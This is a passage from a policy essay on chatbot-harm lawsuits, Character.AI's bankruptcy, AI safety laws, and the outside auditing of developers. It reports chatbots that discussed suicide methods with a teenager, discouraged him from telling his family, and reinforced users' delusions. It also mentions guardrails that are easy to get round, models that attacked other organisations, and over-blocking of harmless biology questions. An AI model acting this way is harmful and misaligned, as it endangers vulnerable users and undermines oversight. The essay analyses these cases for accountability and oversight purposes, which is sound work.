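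The campaign group Tech Justice Law, which helped to bring the case, describes this as a rejection of the free-speech defence. The rejection was provisional, and the company could have raised the defence again later with better arguments. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech organisation FIRE, urged Conway to let a higher court settle the matter immediately, because early decisions about a new technology tend to influence later ones.

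#### What the settlement left open

The case ended before a higher court could rule on the question. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the same defendants had settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not release the terms. Lawyers were still arguing in February over who should share the fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

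The families avoided years of litigation, but the public never heard the evidence tested at a trial. Because the amounts are secret, other developers cannot easily tell how much a similar death might cost them, which weakens the settlement as a deterrent. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects litigation to continue for a long time.

Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, but it can still influence them. The law professor Eric Goldman warned that the ruling might not last. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he suggests that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, but also that a flood of such suits could destroy the AI industry. Neither had happened by late 2026.

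### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their 16-year-old son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had violated its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid bypassing its safeguards.

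Adam's parents will find it difficult to answer the argument from his history, because nobody can observe what would have happened to him without ChatGPT. The argument from the terms of use is weaker, because the safeguards were supposed to protect suicidal teenagers, and OpenAI could expect some teenagers to ignore the rules. The 100 referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but they would not excuse harmful advice in the same conversations. Transluce later found that chatbots often combined referrals with harmful advice.

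Other families and users have sued since. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints in California before adding four more on 14 October 2026. The state's courts have grouped many of these into one proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (number 5431). This lets one judge deal with shared questions, such as which internal documents about GPT-4o OpenAI must hand over, and no family has to pay to argue them alone. Each plaintiff still has to show what ChatGPT did to a particular person.

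Some of the new cases may be better suited to showing this. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, had no history of mental illness, and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into conversations about life as suffering. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI could not blame an earlier illness, as it did in Adam's case. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. They are recovering, so unlike Adam and Mathias, they could testify about what they believed and why. All these claims come from the plaintiffs' lawyers, and no court has tested them yet.

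Internet companies also commonly defend themselves with Section 230, an American law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, courts have so far refused to extend this protection to chatbots. A chatbot writes its own replies, so there is usually no other user to blame.

#### Why the states are suing over OpenAI's promises

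On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits. These suits share outside lawyers and large parts of their text.

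The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix list some of the evidence the states offer: age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for the app, guardrails that users can easily get round, and a pledge to spend more computing power on safety research that OpenAI allegedly did not keep. The states also cite whistleblowers who had warned about the dangers, so the suits build partly on earlier work by journalists and employees.

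Suing a company over its promises has two practical advantages for states. A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers must show that the company's claims were likely to deceive people about something that mattered to them, but it usually does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death. The First Amendment also does not protect misleading advertising, so the states may be able to win without a court deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech.

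But if OpenAI lost, it could promise less and leave ChatGPT unchanged, unless the court also ordered changes to the product. In its defense, the company could argue that a phrase such as "trustworthy and reliable" is ordinary sales talk, which courts often excuse. The states will probably do better challenging specific claims, such as an age rating or a statement that parents will receive alerts.

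The same approach could help against biological misuse. If a developer advertised a filter it knew did not work, a state could sue before anyone used the model in an attack.

State lawsuits can lead to large payments. In August 2026 a federal judge approved a $17.1 billion deal between Meta and 29 states over social media's harm to young people, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The states had begun suing nearly three years earlier. If the OpenAI cases take as long, they will end in 2029, long after the models involved have gone out of use. Nine state courts are also considering similar claims and may reach different conclusions.

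### What happens when the company runs out of money?

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The company had also struggled to bring in revenue, so the lawsuits were not necessarily the cause.

Bankruptcy stops most lawsuits against a company while a court divides its assets among the people it owes. People with injury claims are usually paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The company also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). After such a sale, a family it had harmed could seek a share of the proceeds but generally could not sue the new owner for what the old one did.

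Character.ai's bankruptcy sales will not leave much for creditors to share. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid for the platform at over $32 million, but only $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims, so the two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. If 20 families each proved losses of $5 million, the cash would cover less than half of what they were owed, even with no other creditors. Insurance might add something, but the company has not disclosed its cover.

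The earlier deal with Google involved much more money. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license the company's model and rehired its founders. Two per cent of that sum is $54 million, slightly more than the auction's winning bids combined. Sewell had died in February 2024, and his mother, Garcia, sued that October. Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". Nobody has proved that the founders or Google arranged it to avoid paying victims, but its effect resembles the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described, because most of the value had gone by the time the victims reached court.

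This is why Conway's decision about Google was important. Before the founders left in 2021, Google had refused to release their earlier chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia alleged that Google later supplied technology and computing services that Character.AI could not have existed without. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let her pursue claims that Google had made a defective part of the product and had knowingly helped Character Technologies cause harm. Google, which could afford to pay, joined the settlement. Liability may therefore have worked for the first five families even though the main defendant was close to failure. Later victims will need a defendant that is as rich as Google and as closely connected to the product.

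States face this problem too. Kentucky sued the company and its founders in January 2026, seeking civil penalties, the company's profits and a permanent order against the alleged conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a case that protects the public, but the state cannot simply collect its penalties ahead of other creditors. Kentucky can also pursue the founders because it named them in the suit.

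#### Who gets the users' conversations?

When a chatbot company goes bankrupt, its assets include what people have confided to it. Character.AI had 21 million user accounts. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of these conditions in the standard contract the company offered to bidders. The judge had already indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the auction rules.

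The company says the final deal protects under-18s by excluding their accounts and associated data from the sale. The states' pressure may have helped, but the company has not said why it agreed. Adults' chat histories will transfer to the buyer so that adults can keep using the app. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

*Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a venture fund set up the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, in November 2026. The company has promised to maintain high safety standards and will be liable for harm caused by its own conduct. But a new company whose main asset is a struggling app may also be unable to pay for a serious injury. A court or legislature could address this by requiring such an owner to carry insurance.

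### What do the new rules compel?

Legislators and regulators have also acted without waiting for the courts.

| Measure | What it compels | Penalty or enforcement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots must have a published procedure for preventing suicidal content, and must remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026 |
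| New York's companion law | Operators must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and must regularly remind all users that they are not talking to a human | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy | Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it; professionals may not leave treatment decisions to AI | Up to $10,000 per violation | In force since August 2025 |
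| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, must answer questions about their companion chatbots | Compels information, not product changes | Orders issued September 2025 |
| Italy's decision on Replika | The American company Luka must pay €5 million and bring its companion app into line with privacy law | The Italian data protection authority | Decided April 2025 |

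No published study appears to have measured whether the California and New York laws have made anyone safer, or how many companies comply. Both laws mostly require a company to have a procedure, and neither sets a standard for how well it must work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals therefore does not necessarily show a violation. Lawyers could also dispute whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT is a companion, since California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs.

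According to OpenAI, fewer than 2% of teenage users stay on ChatGPT long enough to see the reminder California requires after three hours. That small group may include the teenagers who most need it, but someone absorbed in a three-hour conversation may dismiss a pop-up. No trial seems to have tested whether the reminder works.

From July 2027, each operator must report to California every year how often it referred users to crisis services. A rise in these referrals could mean that the chatbot had become better at noticing distress, that more of its users were distressed, or that it had begun showing hotline numbers to people who did not need them. The state could learn more by also asking for the share of test conversations in which the chatbot missed a crisis.

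Illinois offers clearer evidence that a law changed companies' behavior. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some therapy app companies had blocked users in states that ban AI therapy, while others had made no changes and were waiting for legal clarity. This shows partial compliance, but not that patients benefited, since some may have turned to ChatGPT instead. The Illinois law hardly applies to general chatbots that are not marketed as therapists, even though many people use them for therapy.

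The FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, used its power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked companies how they test for harm, what they do about underage users and how they make money from engagement. The answers could give outsiders some of the knowledge that only the companies now have. More than a year later, however, the commission does not appear to have published any findings, and no product change can be traced to the inquiry.

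Italy's case shows that enforcement can be slow even with a clear target. The data protection authority first ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data in February 2023, partly because Replika did not check users' ages. When it imposed the fine two years later, the authority found that Luka had added an age check but that it was still deficient. The order therefore had some effect, but not enough. Because the order rested on privacy law, Luka could also comply in full without making Replika's replies any safer for a distressed adult.

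#### Can Washington override the states?

In 2025, some Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also called in the order for a federal law that would replace many of those laws but leave states' child-safety protections in place.

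An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general override by early December 2026, so the companion laws remained in force. The child safety exemption would protect California's rules for minors better than New York's companion law, which covers users of every age. A federal override might also leave ordinary consumer protection law in place, which would let states keep suing over misleading promises.

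### Objections to regulating chatbot conversations

#### Free speech

Developers argue that limiting what chatbots write would unconstitutionally restrict speech. Character Technologies pointed to a long line of cases in which courts dismissed claims that a film, game or song had led someone to suicide or murder, and AEI agreed that there was a great deal of such precedent. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, said that Conway's "punt" had avoided the consequences of leaving chatbot output unprotected. If the output had no protection, a state might forbid chatbots to discuss abortion or criticise the governor.

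The danger is real, but it counts more against some rules than others. A court can order a company to check ages or tell users that they are talking to a machine without deciding which ideas a chatbot may express. California's requirement to prevent suicidal content is more open to this objection because it depends on the subject of the conversation. But a chatbot that urges a particular teenager to act on a suicide plan is different from a novel about suicide, which is the same for every reader and cannot respond to one in danger. Courts have not yet decided how much this difference matters.

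#### Privacy in age checks

To protect minors, a company has to know which users are minors, and it may ask adults for identity documents to find out. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that when Character.AI said it would bar minors from open-ended chat, people immediately asked how it would verify ages. The bankruptcy strengthens the objection to handing over identity documents, because a user who gives a company their passport cannot be sure who will own that company in a year.

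California avoids some of the privacy risk of age checks by applying its rules for minors only when the operator knows a user is a minor, but this gives a careless company a reason not to find out. It would be better for an outside service to check the user's identity document, tell the chatbot company only whether the user is an adult, and then delete its copy, though that service could still suffer a breach. Italy's privacy authority thought Replika should have checked ages despite the privacy risk, because a company that doesn't may collect intimate information from children.

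#### Losing a source of support

Some people say a chatbot has helped them through a crisis. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group, and students who disliked Replika had probably stopped using it before the survey. Still, if even a few of those roughly 30 students were right, a rule that removed the app could lead to deaths.

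This is a stronger argument against bans than against the California and New York laws, which let people keep using companion chatbots. Illinois's law is more likely to deprive someone of help, especially a person who cannot afford a therapist and would have used an app designed with clinicians. The state could reduce that loss by allowing an app once a trial has shown it to be safe and effective, as regulators do with medicines. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors went further than any of the three state laws required, and the company does not appear to have published how those teenagers fared afterwards.

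## Can outsiders check developers' safety work?

Most of the evidence about developers' internal safety work comes from the developers. Anthropic reported an 85% fall in blocked biology questions, and OpenAI reported a 65% to 80% fall in inadequate replies to people in distress. These figures may well be right, but outsiders could not repeat the measurements behind them.

Williams and Scurrell argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) that developers cannot solve this problem by testing harder. A company that wants to launch a product tends to design tests that confirm the product is ready. Its testers are mostly adults with technical jobs, who may not think of what a child or a confused elderly person would type. The company also does most of its testing before release, but dependence on a chatbot builds up over months.

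OpenAI's managers launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though the company's own testers had sensed that something was wrong with it. Self-evaluation can therefore detect problems, and Williams and Scurrell go too far when they conclude that it is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". An outside evaluator might have noticed nothing new, but managers would have found a written warning from one harder to ignore.

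### What must developers disclose?

#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These developers must publish and follow a safety framework describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. When releasing a new model, they must summarise their risk tests, the results and how far outside evaluators took part.

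Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. But the law does not require them to hire an outside evaluator. They must describe their approach to using third parties, and could probably comply by writing that they seldom use them.

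SB 53 covers biological weapons if a model's expert-level help could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It excludes information that is publicly available in similar form elsewhere, so a developer could argue that its chatbot only repeated a textbook. The law does not cover harm to users' mental health, because suicides after separate conversations are not a single incident, however many there are, and reinforcing a delusion is not among the kinds of conduct it lists.

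California's SB 53 has gaps even for the dangers it was meant to address. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply when OpenAI's models attacked other organisations, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Under SB 53, a developer generally has to report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury.

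California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records that disclosure laws don't require it to publish, but officials usually send one only after something has gone wrong.

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company with the full set of duties, though a company that broke several promises could pay more.

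*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends letting companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the technical expertise. Companies disclose the evidence for their safeguards, and government bodies check their claims. The disclosures should also give legislators better evidence for future laws.

Outside checking of developers' safety work is much less developed than disclosure. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how the new laws treat models that companies use internally. They found that California receives summaries of the risks but not the underlying test data, and that neither California's law nor New York's provided for independent verification.

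New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks, file disclosures and report incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains that, unlike most state AI laws, the act concerns catastrophic risk. It therefore covers biological weapons but not ordinary mental health harms, which New York addresses in its law on AI companions.

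The amendments made the act more like California's but gave New York a stronger regulator. The state's Department of Financial Services can write and enforce detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could therefore ask for better evidence as models change, without a new law. Illinois has also passed a law on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

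#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers to health, safety or society. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice.

The code goes further than SB 53 by requiring outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They must also give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may skip the outside assessment if it has shown that the model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if it cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. Qualified evaluators are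 scarce, so a company that offered them poor terms might easily fail to find one and qualify for the second exemption.

The code lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks that every signatory must assess. It does not mention mental illness, but signatories must also consider other risks to public health. The European Commission could argue that these include a chatbot that reinforces delusions in thousands of people.

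Signing is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checking. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. The accord mentions biological, chemical and hacking risks. It creates no new legal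 requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. The companies have until 31 January to set minimum standards for those controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there is a fixed standard to audit against. They set no date for finishing the audits, and no dated commitment requires them to publish the results.

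A company that broke a promise would risk little beyond embarrassment. But if it falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models, a state could perhaps sue it for misleading them, as eight states have sued OpenAI over other promises.

| Rule | Does it cover biological weapons? | Does it cover users' mental health? | Must an outsider check the developer's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
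| California's SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic harm | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for catastrophic harm | No | Not in the version of December 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Yes, by name | Only if it counts as a systemic risk | Yes, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Yes, by name | Not by name | Yes, but the promise is voluntary |

Lawmakers have therefore focused outside checks on the harm that is harder to observe. That makes sense, because journalists and families can expose a chatbot's bad advice but not a weak biology filter. Still, OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress remain unchecked, and none of these rules clearly requires anyone to check them.

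### What do safety frameworks commit developers to?

SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework, so much depends on what the framework contains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. The researchers, most of them from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Vague phrases such as "may consider" earned less than firm commitments. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores.

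The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero on internal audit, in which staff who did not build the safeguards check whether they work as management believes.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which includes board oversight and audits, even though appointing an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough. Copying the best governance commitments would have earned 75%, while the median was 20%.

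A framework can also be a poor guide to what a company does. xAI, for example, had committed to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual technical document. The seven zeros mean only that those frameworks did not mention internal audit, and the companies may still have had auditors. A careful developer with a short document would score lower than a careless one with a detailed document. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some of the scores are now out of date because Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026.

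Most of the frameworks cover two to four kinds of danger, usually from among chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control over AI. OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if it meets several tests, including that the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. That test is more likely to include sudden disasters than the slow growth of a user's dependence, so a developer could follow its framework fully without looking at most mental health harm.

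A law that fines a company for breaking its own framework can also encourage vague commitments. If a developer promises to test a model "as appropriate", nobody can easily prove that it broke the promise. California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a commitment quietly, but it helps less with commitments that were vague from the start.

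### Do self-written plans work in other industries?

Governments have applied laws like SB 53 to other industries for decades. In the 1990s, several American states began requiring factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and write plans for using or releasing less. The states generally did not dictate what the plans should achieve. Lori Bennear (*Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, 2007) compared factories in 14 states with such laws to factories elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 plants. Toxic releases fell by roughly 30% more where factories had to plan, but the benefit lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law.

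This is encouraging for SB 53, because a company that has to examine its own operations may find problems worth fixing. The fading effect suggests that factories made the easy improvements first and then ran out of them. Bennear also had to rely on factories' own pollution reports, so pollution may have fallen less than the reports showed.

Factories may have had a stronger reason than developers to act on their plans. Using less of a chemical saves money, whereas a stricter filter on biology requests can drive customers away. Factories also had to report how many pounds of chemicals they released each year, so anyone could check whether releases fell after a plan was made. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a comparable figure, such as the share of dangerous test requests that a filter misses, so a developer can produce an impressive plan every year without improving its safeguards.

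### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Hiring an outside auditor may not help if the auditor wants to please the company. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, in western India, where many factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

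Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. With the state regulator, they randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it. They assigned auditors to these factories at random instead of letting the factories choose, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

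Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was actually over the limit. The factories also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

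AI companies that choose and pay their own auditors create the same temptation. The White House accord has only six signatories, so an auditor that lost one client over a harsh report might lose a large part of its business. The government could reduce the temptation by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a fund that all the companies pay into. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who leads the auditing non-profit AVERI, has raised the idea of pooled industry funding, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

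AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, and Brundage said it took no payment for work with Google DeepMind. It does accept free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Free use creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, but an auditor that needs this access could still lose it. Refusing fees also limits how many audits a non-profit can do unless donors or governments pay instead.

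Conflicts of interest arise from the shortage of people with the right expertise as well as from money. Since working on the Carnegie report about California's law, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives companies' incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that their advice was biased, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it, whoever pays the audit fee. Making auditors wait before joining a company they had audited would help, though it might discourage good people from becoming auditors.

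The Gujarat method of repeating measurements is harder to apply to chatbots. Smoke has a legal limit and an instrument that measures it, but nobody has set a limit for how often a chatbot may reinforce a delusion. Even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed with one another, so a second rating that differed from an auditor's would not prove that the auditor had lied.

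Rechecking a sample of results could still expose plain misreporting. Suppose an auditor scores 1,000 test conversations and deliberately records 100 of the chatbot's failures as successes. Someone who rescored 30 conversations at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false score, if the false scores were obvious on a second reading. This would take far less work than repeating the audit.

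### Do inspections prevent injuries?

An honest audit is useful only if it leads somebody to act. Evidence that workplace inspections lead to action is hard to get, because officials often inspect a workplace after an accident, and accidents would probably become less frequent after an unusually bad year even without an inspection.

California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random among employers in dangerous industries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Inspections reduced the injury rate by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected employers lost sales, cut jobs or went out of business more often.

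But more inspections do not always help. In a second Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of inspections at randomly chosen factories, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator mainly punished extreme polluters, and its own staff were better at finding them than the extra random visits were. So an inspection is more likely to change behaviour if it finds violations serious enough for the regulator to punish.

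California's inspectors could fine an employer and order it to fix a hazard, while an auditor hired under the White House accord can only report to a committee of the company's board. The committee might act, but it also answers to shareholders who want new products. Regulators could strengthen the audits by requiring companies to send them the full report and a deadline for each repair.

Workplace injuries are also easier to count than harms to chatbot users, because employers record them and injured workers claim compensation. No comparable record exists for chatbot users, so even if an inspection programme reduced harm, the reduction might not be detectable. For example, an inspector could measure whether a filter for biological weapons content had improved, but not whether it had prevented an attack.

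Researchers also couldn't repeat the California study with six developers, because six is too few to compare inspected companies with uninspected ones. A regulator could instead choose at random which of a company's models to inspect, or in which month. It could then compare later test results for the inspected and uninspected models, though a company that learned something from one inspection might apply it to all its models.

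### How much can an outsider see?

Auditors can also miss a problem because the developer controls what they see. Brundage and co-authors (2026) define an audit of a leading AI developer as a rigorous outside check of its safety claims, systems and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Stating the level would help readers tell a two-week test from a serious investigation, since a system could be called "audited" after either.

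#### Published terms

Transluce's study of mental health conversations is a good example of partial access on publicly disclosed terms. Transluce published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a detailed disclosure of how the working conditions may have affected its access and independence. The disclosure follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

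The template lets other evaluators ask for the same terms, and readers can judge what the companies might have been able to influence. Transluce also released its simulated conversations, fictional users and scoring rules, so a critic who doubts a score can read the conversation behind it. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figure for inadequate replies in this way.

However, companies can decline to sign such an agreement next time. An evaluator that depends on their goodwill may soften its criticism, even if the contract guarantees its right to publish. A law could remove that pressure by giving qualified evaluators a right of access, much as the EU code does for the evaluators that its signatories appoint.

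#### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

Outside testing has usually required one party to trust the other. An evaluator that shares its questions risks the developer training a model to answer them, and a developer that shares its model risks having it stolen. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) described a way around this, which it calls a double-blind evaluation. The model is run on the questions inside a sealed computing environment, where neither party can see what the other has supplied.

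AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute used the double-blind method on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated the tests. The method could suit biology especially well, because a list of the most dangerous questions is dangerous to share. But it protects only the test, and an evaluator cannot use it to find out whether the company responds to suspicious accounts or how many staff read alerts about suicidal users.

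#### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator could work inside an AI company for months, reading internal documents and talking to staff. GovAI published a paper on embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Anthropic has an arrangement with the consulting company Accenture. An embedded evaluator could have learned that OpenAI's testers disliked the GPT-4o update, which no test of the finished model would have revealed. The evaluator could also check whether a safeguard that passed a test in March was still switched on in June.

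The nuclear industry has long used on-site inspectors. Kwon and Casper point out that government inspectors at American plants have immediate access to monitoring data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which employs them, limits how many years an inspector may stay at one plant, because people who work together every day tend to become friends. An AI evaluator who shares an office with the safety team faces the same risk, and regular rotation would be a simple precaution.

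Accenture has a further conflict of interest because it does other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the companies announced a partnership to sell AI services to large organisations, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A harsh finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Auditors have faced the same conflict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and the following year Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Accenture's evaluators may still do good work, but government inspectors or a firm with no other business with Anthropic would be easier to trust.

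### Secrets and private conversations

Developers can legitimately withhold some safety information from the public because attackers and thieves could use it. SB 53 lets them remove details from their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, and keep the original for five years. The state also keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

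Developers can also use these exceptions to hide embarrassing information, and a reader who sees only the redacted version cannot tell whether they have done so. An auditor who reads the full document could check whether the redactions were necessary and publish a few figures that are safe to release, such as how often the filter missed a dangerous request.

Secrecy about a test's rules is harder to justify than secrecy about its contents. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked President Trump to publish the federal government's testing framework. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports critics' fear that the government may be deciding in private which companies get a head start. Officials could keep dangerous test questions secret and still publish who gets tested, who does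 the testing, and what happens after a failure.

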